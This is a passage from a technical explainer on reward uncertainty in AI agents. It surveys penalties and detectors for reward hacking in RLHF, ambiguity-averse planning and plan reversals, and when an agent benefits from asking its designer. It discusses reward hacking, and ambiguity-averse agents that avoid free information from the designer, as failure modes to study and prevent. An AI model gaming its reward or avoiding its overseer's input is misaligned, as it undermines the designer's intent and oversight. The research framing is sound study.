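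Other methods put the pessimism into the policy's training objective. Hahami and colleagues cite Gupta and others (2025), who do this with a preference-based objective.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Eisenstein and colleagues proposed further work on uncertainty estimates that explicitly account for distance from the comparison data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take a similar approach but measure distance from the starting model's responses. Their reward model compresses each response into a list of features, and training encourages it to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay unusually far from the starting model's responses in this feature space. During reinforcement learning, Miao and colleagues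 subtract a penalty for that distance from the reward, with the distance measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between features.

The connection with ignorance is clearest when the reward depends on a single feature and someone estimates the slope from n noisy observations. At d standard deviations from the average observation, uncertainty about the slope adds variance proportional to d²/n to the predicted reward, so penalising the squared distance is equivalent to penalising that variance. Miao and colleagues prove that their own penalty corresponds to a pessimistic objective in their feature space.

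Unlike an ensemble, this penalty does not depend on reward models disagreeing. It also allows more freedom than a KL penalty, which penalises changes in wording even when they don't affect the features. But it measures distance from the starting model's responses rather than from the responses people compared. If annotators later compared many unusual responses, the larger n would shrink the variance, but the distance could stay the same.

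Another weakness of the compression is that, in a case like Lavaland, it could make a response involving lava look familiar. If lava never appears in the comparisons, a lava feature does not help predict them, so training may discard it.

Miao and colleagues also use the distance to detect reward hacking. Assuming normally distributed features, they flag a response if fewer than 1% of the starting model's responses would be at least as distant, and they track the share of flagged responses during training. About 1% should be flagged before training starts, so a developer would look for a rise above that level. In their evaluations, GPT-4 preferred responses from language models trained with the new reward model, and the distance penalty improved the results further. However, GPT-4 both identified the reward hacking and judged the final quality, so its biases could affect both.

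### What does the spread measure?

A penalty on spread treats all disagreement the same, but disagreement can come from wrong labels, differences between people, or ignorance of what anyone would want. Suppose a standard response is worth 4 to everyone, and developers want to know how a new one compares. The next table shows what a reward model would learn from unlimited or no Bradley–Terry comparisons between the two.

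| The new response | Labels in its favour | Learned score minus the standard response's score |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 to everyone, but 25% of labels are flipped | 75% | 1.09 |
| Worth 10 to half the annotators and 0 to the others | 51% | 0.03 |
| Unlike anything the annotators have compared | None | Not determined by the data |

In the first row, the flipped labels shrink the difference from 6 to 1.09, but every ensemble member would learn the same number, so there would be no spread. With limited data, the members fit the errors differently, which probably explains why the variance in Coste and colleagues' ensembles started much higher when they flipped labels. The best remedy is better labels or a model that accounts for labelling errors. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training also records 51% and 99% preferences as the same label. They recommend recording annotators'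 confidence and training with a scoring rule that preserves it.

In the second row, the annotators disagree because they want different things. With unlimited comparisons, an ensemble would again have no spread, even though opinion is evenly divided. The comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If scores are comparable across annotators, the new response is worth 5 on average, one point more than the standard response, but the learned difference is only 0.03.

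Whether to penalise this kind of disagreement depends on the designer's goal. If she wants the highest average satisfaction and knows how opinion is divided, the new response is worth 5 and she has no ignorance to penalise. If she cares about how badly each user might do, giving everyone the new response is a gamble like Coin, with an even chance of 10 or 0 for a user drawn at random, and a penalty expresses risk aversion. She could do better than giving everyone the same response by finding out which kind of user is asking. Giving the new response to the half who like it and the standard one to the rest averages 7.

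Reward models that output a distribution can keep some of this information. Hahami and colleagues describe a method by Dorka (2024) that learns such a distribution and optimises its lower quantiles, and one by Sun and others (2025) that penalises the policy for the distribution's uncertainty. But a distribution learned from people's choices may reflect their disagreements more than gaps in the training data. An agent that optimises a lower quantile may then avoid divisive responses but accept ones that nobody has evaluated.

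*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* deliberately penalises both. It tests the idea in grid worlds and on simulated robots, not on language models. The agent scores each action by

average value / (1 + λ · (α · s_m + β · s_h))

where s_m is the standard deviation among its own value estimates, s_h is the standard deviation among three simulated annotators, and the other letters are weights. In a 10-by-10 grid with traps that offered a deceptively high reward, visits to the traps fell from about 4,290 with a standard method to 274, a reduction of 93.6%. In a separate test, trap visits fell from 16.2 to 9 when the agent discounted only for annotator disagreement, to 4 when it discounted only for disagreement among its own estimates, and to about zero when it used both.

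The experiment made the traps easier to detect, because one simulated annotator had five times as much noise there as elsewhere. Besides avoiding the traps, the agent may have failed to reach the goal. In the smallest grid, its average true return was −4.0, exactly the return from taking all 40 permitted steps without reaching the goal, although according to the text the agent learned to reach it.

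The formula can also favour uncertainty, because dividing by a larger number lowers a positive value but raises a negative one. If an action has an average value of −6 and the denominator is 2, its score is −3, so the agent prefers it to a certain −4. The paper proves that its penalty works as intended only for positive values, whereas subtracting a penalty would work for both.

Only the third row of the table resembles Unclear, where the agent does not know what its designer wants. More comparisons of familiar responses won't show how good the new response is, and the members of an ensemble may agree about it by chance. Even a reliable measure of the ensemble's uncertainty would cover only uncertainty about what the annotators would choose. If annotators consistently prefer flattering answers and the designer does not want flattery, more data makes the reward models more certain of the wrong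 reward.

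## Why might an ambiguity-averse agent abandon its own plan?

An ambiguity-averse Rob who tosses a coin to choose between Unclear and Mirror may not want to act on the result. The same problem can arise when the coin is part of the world rather than part of his policy. He may then reject the plan he preferred at the start, even though he has learned nothing about the reward.

Suppose a fair coin, unrelated to the true reward, sends Rob left or right at a fork. On the left he can take Sure or Unclear, and on the right, Sure or Mirror. As before, Sure is worth 4, Unclear is worth 10 under hypothesis A and 0 under B, and Mirror is worth 0 under A and 10 under B. A and B are equally likely. Before the coin lands, he can choose among four plans. The last three columns of the table give each plan's certainty equivalents.

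| Plan (left, right) | Average if A | Average if B | Maxmin | Ambiguity-averse (φ = √) | Risk-averse (u = √) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, Sure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unclear, Sure | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4.12 | 3.21 |
| Sure, Mirror | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4.12 | 3.21 |
| Unclear, Mirror | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

A maxmin Rob plans to take Unclear on the left and Mirror on the right, because each does well where the other fails. Then the coin sends him left. He can no longer take Mirror, and Unclear has a worst case of 0, so he takes Sure. He would have taken Sure on the right too. A Rob with φ = √ also switches to Sure, because Unclear has a certainty equivalent of 2.5 once he is on the left. By switching, he loses one point on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Over a thousand trips through the fork, he would earn about 5,000 by following the plan, but he earns 4,000 by switching.

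Rob hasn't made a mistake in updating. The coin carries no information about A or B, so his posterior should stay where it was.

An expected-utility maximiser never reverses in this way. It values a plan at

½ · U(choice on the left) + ½ · U(choice on the right)

where U is its expected utility from that choice. Each side adds its own term, so the best plan combines the best choice on the left with the best choice on the right, whatever the shape of u. With u = √, Rob plans to take Sure on both sides and does. If he is risk-neutral, he plans to take Unclear and Mirror and does that.

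### The branch that did not happen

An ambiguity-averse agent might abandon its own plan because its preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose Rob prefers Sure to Unclear, but a coin flip will decide whether he gets the one he picks or Mirror instead. Independence requires him still to pick Sure. However, the worst case is 2 if he combines Sure with Mirror and 5 if he combines Unclear with Mirror, so he plans to take Unclear. If the coin then gives him his pick, he prefers Sure again and wants to switch.

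Rob changes his mind only when the other branch hedges the one he is on. Maxmin agents obey independence when the third prize has known odds, so the reversal disappears in that case. If the right-hand side offered only Coin, Rob would value Sure on the left at 4.5 and Unclear at 2.5 before the toss, then at 4 and 0 after it, so he would choose Sure both times.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) separate two requirements that conflict in Rob's choices. Dynamic consistency means still wanting to follow the original plan when a later choice arrives. Consequentialism means ignoring payoffs on branches that can no longer occur. An agent that satisfies both for every possible piece of news obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, so it can't make Ellsberg's choices. Savochkin and colleagues quote the economist Marciano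 Siniscalchi's 2009 remark that a modeller "can essentially pick any two out of three ingredients": consistency, consequentialism and full freedom in how to represent ambiguity.

Reversals can also occur when all the odds are known, if the agent maximises the CVaR of its return. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α = 0.1. An agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state where it must choose between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which the agent reaches this state. The gamble averages 0.7 over those cases, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it arrives, it considers the worst tenth of what can still happen, which is −2, and takes the 0.

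BROIL also reverses its choice at Rob's fork if a program solves the problem again after the toss. With α = ½, BROIL values the plan at 5 for any λ, but it prefers Sure to Unclear by itself when λ is below 0.8.

### One worst case for the whole route, or a new one at each step

The two pessimistic planners in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* treat this problem differently. The route-wide planner scores a trajectory by

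min over θ of Σ_t r_θ(s_t)

and the per-step planner scores it by

Σ_t min over θ of r_θ(s_t)

The route-wide planner scores a trajectory under the single hypothesis that is worst for it as a whole. The per-step planner can use a different hypothesis at every step, so its score is never higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the route-wide problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, because its score may not split into separate rewards for each state. The per-step problem is still an MDP, because each state has a fixed reward, which is its lowest under any hypothesis. An agent that maximises the total of fixed rewards has no reason to abandon its plan, so the per-step planner is dynamically consistent.

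The per-step planner is also very cautious. Splitting the time evenly between Unclear and Mirror guarantees 5, but the planner assumes B while Rob works on Unclear and A while he works on Mirror, so it values this schedule at 0 and prefers Sure. At the fork, it values "Unclear if left, Mirror if right" at 0 for the same reason.

The route-wide planner values the half-and-half schedule correctly, but Rob must remember what he has already done to follow it through. Suppose he finishes his time on Unclear and then replans, counting only the reward still to come. Half a job of Mirror has a worst case of 0 and half a job of Sure is worth 2, so he switches to Sure, and his total becomes 7 under A and 2 under B. If he also counts the reward from his earlier work, 5 under A and 0 under B, his worst-case total is 5 with Mirror and 2 with Sure, so he finishes the schedule. When the environment has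 no randomness, keeping a running total for each hypothesis is enough to prevent reversals. It does not help at the fork, where the hedge lies on a branch that Rob never visits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two planners before their main experiment and found the per-step version "substantially more robust". They suggest this is because the posterior is represented by a sample. The per-step planner can account for two dangers if lava is bad in one sampled reward function and a second terrain is bad in another. The route-wide planner needs a single sampled function in which every terrain on the route that might be bad is bad. Suppose a route crosses five unfamiliar terrains, each independently bad with probability one half. In a sample of 20 reward functions, each terrain is almost certain to be bad at least once, but the chance that at least one function makes all five bad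 is only 47%.

This explanation was not tested. If it is right, the finding is better evidence about the effects of small samples than about which planner is better in principle. With an exact posterior in which the terrains are unrelated, "all five are bad" is one of the hypotheses, and the two planners give that route the same score. Their scores differ for Unclear and Mirror because no hypothesis makes both bad. The main experiment counted only contact with lava, so a more conservative planner would also look better there even if it gave up reward.

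Like other maxmin rules, both planners depend on which outcome is assigned zero reward under each hypothesis. If Alice subtracts Sure's reward from everything, Unclear is worth +6 or −4, and Rob takes Sure. If she subtracts Unclear's reward instead, Sure is worth −6 or +4, and he takes Unclear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the option set to zero is chosen unless the alternative is better under every hypothesis. They tried three reference points. The first fixed the value of the starting state at zero, which makes an uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. The second compared each trajectory with all the others available under the same hypothesis. The third, which performed best, set the value of the training environment's average features to zero, so the robot tends to seek out what it would have met in training. They think it did well because the training and test maps were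 similar, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

### Rectangular sets of beliefs

A general result in economics covers the per-step planner. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) considers a maxmin agent that updates each prior in its set by Bayes' rule and ignores branches that can no longer occur. It shows that the agent is dynamically consistent only if the set is rectangular. At Rob's fork, a prior consists of the probability that he goes left, the probability of A if he goes left, and the probability of A if he goes right. The set is rectangular if combining these three probabilities from different priors in the set always gives a prior that is also in the set.

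Rob's set isn't rectangular. It may contain every probability for A, but in each prior that probability is the same on the left and on the right, because the coin is independent of what Alice wants. To make the set rectangular, Rob must add priors in which B is true if the coin sends him left and A is true if it sends him right. The plan is then worth 0, as it is to the per-step planner. Rob therefore chooses Sure for both sides at the outset and never changes his mind.

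Every set of priors has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, and Epstein and Schneider show a possible drawback of using this larger set. They use Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and an agent who thinks the chance of blue is between ⅙ and ½. Someone draws a ball and first tells the agent only whether it is green. The table gives the worst-case chance of winning each of two bets.

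| | Bet on red or green | Bet on blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, before any news | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After hearing that the ball is not green | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged set, before any news | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The agent makes Ellsberg's usual choice with the original set and then regrets it. Enlarging the set makes the agent consistent, but only because it no longer makes that choice at the start. The enlargement also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the agent first heard whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

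Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in the urn example, but they consider rectangular sets natural in much of economics and finance. In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by one at each date, and the chance of moving up can lie anywhere in an interval, regardless of what happened before. An adversary that chooses a new chance from the interval at each date therefore only does things the agent considers possible.

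A true reward is different, because one function scores the whole task. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the laws an agent considers possible from the priors it uses to evaluate plans, because those priors also reflect how it reasons about later choices. So Rob doesn't have to believe that Alice's wishes depend on a coin. But he has to choose as if they might, and he rejects a plan that beats Sure under both hypotheses he considers possible.

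### Valuing a plan backwards

Smooth ambiguity preferences have a similar remedy. In *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences* (2009), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji have the agent work back from its last decision, replacing everything that follows each stage with a certainty equivalent. This makes the agent consistent and allows dynamic programming, the standard way of solving a long problem one step at a time. With φ = √, Rob values Unclear on the left and Mirror on the right at 2.5 each. He averages these over the coin and values the plan at 2.5 too, so he chooses Sure on both sides.

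The hedge has again lost its value, though less completely than under a rectangular set. The recursive rule can also now disagree with the smooth model applied to whole plans. Savochkin and colleagues prove that, apart from two special cases, smooth preferences over whole plans can satisfy both consistency and consequentialism only if φ is exponential. Even then, the agent's beliefs must meet a condition similar to rectangularity. If the odds at the fork are known, the agent's ignorance about one side must be independent of its ignorance about the other. Rob doesn't meet this condition, because the same hypothesis determines the value of both Unclear and Mirror.

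Independence would not be enough to keep Rob to his plan if he used the same κ throughout. Before the toss, the return on the left counts for only half in a plan's average, and an exponential φ makes him less cautious about smaller stakes. Suppose different facts about Alice determine the values of Unclear and Mirror, and κ is 8. Before the toss, Rob compares the options on the left as he would with κ = 16, which makes Unclear worth 4.23. After the toss, he compares them with κ = 8, which makes Unclear worth 3.53, so he switches to Sure. To stay consistent, he must double κ once he is on the left. Risk aversion needs no such adjustment. Hansen and Miao show that, in an example with a single final payoff, one coefficient of risk aversion gives the same value however finely the agent divides the time before the payoff.

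A designer who wants φ = √ also cannot have recursive preferences that satisfy a standard monotonicity condition (roughly, that a plan at least as good in every state is at least as good overall). Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove that such preferences must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that adding the same sure amount to every payoff does not change the agent's caution. Maxmin and exponential φ have this property, but the square root does not.

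Methods that apply CVaR again at every stage are also consistent, but they make the agent more cautious with each added stage. With α = 0.1, if the worst outcome requires a one-in-ten event at each of three successive stages, its probability is one in a thousand, yet the nested calculation treats it as certain. Gagne and Dayan give an example in which such an agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

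### Letting the plan shape the update

Rob can keep the full value of the hedge if he gives up consequentialism. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007), a maxmin agent keeps only some of its priors after hearing news, and which ones it keeps depends on what it had planned to do. It must keep at least one prior under which the planned choice is still the best available. It may keep another only if the planned choice has at least as high an expected value under that prior as under the first.

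At the fork, Rob's set of priors includes every probability for A. Once he is on the left, Unclear is at least as good as Sure if A has a probability of 0.4 or more. The most cautious rule that Hanany and Klibanoff allow keeps the priors that meet this condition and drops the rest. The worst case for Unclear is then 4, the same as Sure, so he has no reason to switch. If the coin had sent him right, he would have dropped every prior that gives A a probability above 0.6.

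They extended the approach to other ambiguity-averse preferences, including the smooth model, in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009). Savochkin and colleagues describe their rule for the smooth model, which multiplies the usual posterior weight of each hypothesis by

φ′(average return of the whole plan) / φ′(average return from here on)

where φ′ is the slope of φ. For an exponential φ with κ = 5, this raises Rob's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.88 if the coin sends him left and lowers it to 0.12 if the coin sends him right. Unclear is then worth 7.17 to him, and he takes it.

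These numbers are hard to accept as beliefs, because a coin toss has no bearing on what Alice wants, yet Rob becomes fairly sure of whichever hypothesis favours his plan. He would make mistakes if he used the altered posterior for anything else, such as predicting her answer to a question. He therefore needs to keep his ordinary posterior as well and use the altered one only to carry out the plan.

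Another example from Hanany and Klibanoff shows that the dependence on the plan is unavoidable. In their version of the three-colour urn, 40 balls are black and 80 are red or yellow. The agent can bet on black or on red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. A typical Ellsberg agent plans to bet on black if yellow pays nothing, and on red if yellow pays 1 whichever bet it makes. If the agent gives black and red equal probability after learning that the ball is not yellow, it can keep to either plan. Suppose the agent is also offered a third option that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red. Its original plans stay the same, but to keep to them it must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1, so no single set of updated beliefs can support both plans.

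Hanany and Klibanoff also prove limits on these rules. The planned choice will still be optimal, but no rule can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of the alternatives or guarantee that a strict preference for the planned choice never weakens to indifference. The rules seem manageable in practice, since Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms that they describe as easy to implement.

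Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, achieves consistency without discarding any priors. It represents uncertainty as a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a constant. The agent scores a plan by adding each constant to the plan's expected return under the matching distribution, then taking the lowest total. When the agent learns something new, it removes the branches that did not occur and adds to each constant the amount those branches contributed to its plan's expected return under the matching distribution.

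Rob starts with constants of zero. Going left removes the right-hand branch, where he planned to take Mirror. Under A, Mirror is worth 0, so the constant stays at 0. Under B, it is worth 10 with probability one half, so the constant becomes 5. Outcomes on the left keep their original weight of one half.

| Choice on the left | Total if A | Total if B | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | ½ · 10 + 0 = 5 | ½ · 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |
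| Sure | ½ · 4 + 0 = 2 | ½ · 4 + 5 = 7 | 2 |

Rob takes Unclear, which has the same value as the plan had before the toss. The constants account for the branches that never happened, just as the running totals accounted for his earlier work on Unclear. His relative odds on A and B also stay the same, so he does not have to treat the coin toss as evidence about Alice.

However, Rob has to know what he would have done on the other side. If his plan had been to take Sure on the right, both constants would be 2. The lowest total would then be 2 for Unclear and 4 for Sure, so he would take Sure. With this update, Rob therefore keeps to either plan once he has adopted it. To find the better one, he still has to compare whole plans before the toss, which can take much more calculation than working backwards in a long task with many branches.

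### Commitment and planning around a later self

Alice can also have Rob compute his policy once and prevent him from revising it. BROIL's linear program already produces a complete policy that a robot could follow without revising it. Gagne and Dayan describe an equivalent method for CVaR that changes α as the agent acts. In their example, α rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches the second choice, because everything that can happen there belongs to the worst tenth of the original cases.

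A committed agent's choices depend on when it made its plan. If Alice switches on a second robot just after the coin has sent it left, it will commit to Sure, while Rob, who has the same posterior but committed earlier, will take Unclear. Rob would take Sure too if Alice restarted him at that point or if his software replanned at every step. Commitment also covers only the contingencies that the original policy anticipated. A robot that meets something outside its model has to plan again, and it can then reverse its earlier plan.

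If Rob can't commit, he can still predict what he will do later. This approach is called consistent planning. It goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, and people usually interpret it as a game between a person's successive selves, but Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) shows that assumptions about a single person's preferences over decision trees can fully characterise it. Rob foresees that he would take Sure on either side, so he values the fork at 4 and does not consider the plan when he decides.

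This prevents surprises but does not recover the lost point. It also gives Rob a reason to restrict his own later choices. Before the toss, he would trade up to one point for a device that removes Sure from both sides of the fork, or for a way to choose between "safe" and "risky" without finding out which side he is on. Such an agent can therefore refuse free information, which critics cite as an objection to ambiguity aversion.

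## When is it worth asking the designer?

The value of information is how much more a decision is worth to an agent if it can learn something first than if it must choose straight away. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

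The proof is short. Suppose Rob could hear one of several answers e. If he doesn't ask, he has to pick a single option f for all of them, and the best he can do is

max over f of Σ_e P(e) · U(f given e)

If he asks, he can pick a different option after each answer:

Σ_e P(e) · max over f of U(f given e)

The second amount is at least as large, because he could still pick the same option every time. It is larger if some answer would lead him to a better option.

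In the lava example, a neutral Rob who can't ask takes the direct route, which is 4 points better than the detour on average. If Alice will tell him what lava is worth, he takes the direct route only when it is better. That happens half the time and gains him 24 points, so he averages 12 points more than the detour gives, and her answer is worth 8 points. If lava were worth +1,000 or −1,000 per cell, her answer would be worth 998 points. So when Rob can ask, the spread of the posterior matters even to an agent that averages.

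"Free" means that asking doesn't change what any outcome is worth. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) exclude cases such as a friend offering to tell you how your novel ends. The result holds on average, so a particular answer can still be bad news. Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the result can fail when the facts in question are not independent of what the agent does. For Rob, that could happen if Alice's wishes depended on which option he chose.

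### What a perfect answer is worth

Suppose Rob can choose Sure, which is worth 4, or Unclear, which is worth 10 under hypothesis A and 0 under B. Alice can tell him which hypothesis is true. If she does, he will take Unclear under A and get 10, or take Sure under B and get 4. The table gives certainty equivalents, first for this menu and then with Mirror (0 under A, 10 under B) added.

| Rule | Sure and Unclear: no answer | With answer | Gain | Mirror added: no answer | With answer | Gain |
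|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Ambiguity-averse (φ = √) | 4 | 6.66 | 2.66 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Maxmin, A between 0.3 and 0.7 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Maxmin, any probability for A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

If Sure and Unclear are the only options, the full maxmin agent has no reason to ask. In the worst case, B is true and the agent takes Sure, as it would have done without asking. The same happens with the lava. Rob can take the detour whether or not he asks, so asking doesn't improve his worst case. Although he is the robot most careful about lava, he won't ask whether it is bad if the question takes even a second of Alice's time.

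Mirror changes this because every hypothesis now has an option worth 10. The maxmin agent's gain from asking rises from 0 to 6, a larger increase than under any other rule. (If it can toss a coin between Unclear and Mirror and treats the toss as a hedge, it already has 5 without asking, so the answer is worth 5, the same as to the neutral agent.) Whether a pessimistic agent asks therefore depends less on how uncertain it is than on whether a bad answer would send it back to a safe fallback.

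With an exponential φ and the menu of Sure and Unclear, the designer's answer becomes more valuable to Rob as his ambiguity aversion increases, then less valuable. It is worth 2.39 at κ = 20, 2.63 at κ ≈ 12.2, 2.15 at κ = 5 and 0.69 at κ = 1, where a lower κ means more aversion. The value rises at first because aversion lowers what Rob expects from Unclear, which he would choose without asking. Below κ ≈ 12.2 he would choose Sure without asking, so more aversion only lowers what he expects from asking.

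### A perfect answer never hurts

Let π be the policy Rob would choose without asking, and let π_θ be the best policy if θ is true. Then for every hypothesis

V_θ(π_θ) ≥ V_θ(π)

because π is one of the policies he could have picked. Asking therefore gives him at least as much under every hypothesis. All the rules in the table are monotone, which means that they never rank a plan lower for doing at least as well under every hypothesis, and the same is true of CVaR and multiplier preferences. So asking ranks at least as high as not asking. Rob will also carry out the plan, because once he knows θ he has no ambiguity left to dislike and simply picks the policy with the highest V_θ.

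The proof doesn't cover rules that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, since they are not monotone. Suppose Rob subtracts twice the standard deviation between hypotheses, and consider the earlier object worth 4 under A and 104 under B. He values asking at 54 − 2 · 50 = −46. If he doesn't ask, he gets Sure, which he values at 4. He would therefore give up as many as 50 points to keep Alice from telling him about a possible windfall.

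### A partial answer can hurt

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. Rob can take Coin, which pays 10 for heads and 0 for tails, or he can take Sure. Alice has seen the coin and knows which of A and B is true. She offers to tell him only whether the two match, where heads matches A and tails matches B.

Let q be the probability of A. She says "match" with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. If she says "match", the coin is heads exactly when A is true, so the probability of heads changes from ½ to q. If she says "no match", the probability of heads becomes 1 − q.

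A maxmin Rob who allows every value of q values Coin at 5 before the message. After either message, Coin's worst case is 0, so he takes Sure, which is worth 4. He can foresee this, so he values the decision at 4 with the message and 5 without it. The message is worth −1 to him, and he would sacrifice up to one point to avoid hearing it.

An agent with a single posterior can have the same problem. "Match" turns Coin into Unclear, and "no match" turns it into Mirror. With φ = √, Rob values either at 2.5, so he also switches to Sure and loses 1. The neutral agent takes Coin before and after the message, so the message is worth nothing to it. A risk-averse agent with u = √ takes Sure both times, so it loses nothing either. The maxmin agent also loses nothing if its range for q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because Coin is then still worth at least 4 after the message.

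Ordinary reactions can carry this sort of information. If Alice looks into a box that Rob can't see inside and smiles, Rob learns that the contents suit her taste, but not what the contents are or what her taste is.

She could avoid the harm by telling him everything. If Rob hears both whether the coin matches and which hypothesis is true, he knows how the coin landed, and he gets 10 or 4 with even odds under either hypothesis. This is worth 7 to him, 2 more than Coin. Hearing only whether the coin matches is worth −1, and hearing only θ is worth 0 because neither Coin nor Sure depends on it, but hearing both is worth +2. However, a maxmin Rob who has heard only "match" won't ask for the rest, because he is now choosing between Sure and what amounts to Unclear, and a perfect answer is worth nothing to him in that choice.

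This widening of the probabilities after either possible message is called dilation, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed it in 1993. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) gave an example in which it leads an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. In Bradley and Steele's version, 10 black and 10 white marbles are split between two urns, ten in each, in an unknown way. A coin toss picks an urn, and a bet that a marble drawn from it is black pays 3 or loses 1. Before the agent learns which urn was picked, black has a probability of one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. After learning which urn it was, a maxmin agent considers any probability of black possible and refuses the bet.

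Bradley and Steele explain the result by treating Rob as a committee in which one member is certain of A and another is certain of B. Each member would welcome Alice's message if deciding alone, because each thinks it would reveal how the coin landed and let them earn 7 on average. But they interpret the message in opposite ways, so a committee that adopts its most pessimistic member's valuation will take Sure after hearing it. Each member foresees this and prefers that the committee hear nothing.

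### Should Rob ignore the message?

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, accept that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even relevant information. Bradley and Steele consider it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, since a sensible person could disregard evidence that didn't help. An agent that updates automatically and then chooses afresh can't disregard it. Rob had the same problem at the fork, where a coin toss led him to abandon his plan. If he commits to a plan before Alice speaks, he can choose "take Coin whatever she says", so her message can't leave him worse off.

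Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule. Their rule rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every probability distribution in the set. After Alice's message, Coin gives an average of anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on the distribution, and Sure gives 4, so the rule permits both. They prove that the rule never requires an agent to give something up to avoid free evidence, although it can permit this. That may be enough for a person, but a program needs a way to choose among the permitted options. If the designer has it choose the one with the best worst case, Rob foresees that he will take Sure, and the message is worth −1 again.

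### Answers that may be wrong

Alice can also misjudge what she wants. Suppose her answer about A and B is right 80% of the time, and Rob again chooses between Sure and Unclear. If he takes Unclear when she says A and Sure when she says B, he averages 8.8 under A and 3.2 under B. A neutral Rob values this plan at 6, so the answer is worth 1 instead of 2. If his set of priors gives A probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, the plan is worth 4.88 and the answer is worth 0.88.

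If the set contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1, he learns nothing. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on A by 4 each time Alice says A, but for any number of such answers, the set includes a prior on A low enough to leave A improbable, so even a hundred such answers in a row wouldn't persuade him to take Unclear. A designer who wants a maxmin agent to learn from fallible people therefore has to rule out the most extreme priors in advance.

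### Choosing questions by how much they reveal

Mindermann and colleagues built active inverse reward design, a system that chooses its own questions. Each question is a small set of candidate reward functions, and Alice picks the one that would produce the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its posterior as in inverse reward design, except that the likelihood's denominator covers only the functions in the question, so it takes much less computation.

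A small set is meant to make Alice compare behaviours that she would never choose herself. For the flight-booking program that never learned about red-eyes, the system can offer her one reward function that buys a $6 red-eye and another that buys an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she would pay more to avoid a red-eye.

To select a question, the system maximises its expected information gain,

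H(answer) − Σ_θ μ(θ) · H(answer given θ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. The second removes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice would answer them at random.

Unlike the value of information, information gain ignores stakes. If the odds are even, learning whether lava is worth +10 or −10 yields one bit, and so does learning whether grass is worth −0.1 or −0.2. A question still scores well when the agent has a safe fallback, so using this measure avoids the maxmin agent's lack of curiosity. Alice's offer to say whether the coin matches scores zero, because that message by itself does not change the odds on A and B.

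Mindermann and colleagues tested the system on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The agent asked 20 questions per run, and a program simulated Alice's answers. After as few as five questions, the agent behaved better in new environments than it did with the original method, even when the questions were small and chosen at random. Choosing questions for information gain improved the results substantially. Building each question up one reward function at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions.

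The system could also learn a reward with interactions between features while asking only about linear rewards. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and still performed badly in new environments. An agent that asks until it is no longer uncertain may therefore stop with the wrong answer. The planner in these tests used the mean of the posterior, so it ignored any remaining uncertainty. Because every question concerned a single training environment, the system could not learn the value of a feature missing from that environment, such as lava.

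Liampas addressed both problems. His agent groups the environments it encounters during use into batches, asks about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. A version of the earlier method that used one environment came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. With batches, the agent identified it after 10 to 30 updates. Each update needs its own answer, because the person answers the same question separately for every environment in the batch. Batching therefore reduces the number of answers needed as well as the computation. When Liampas used a single answer for a whole batch, the posterior did not converge.

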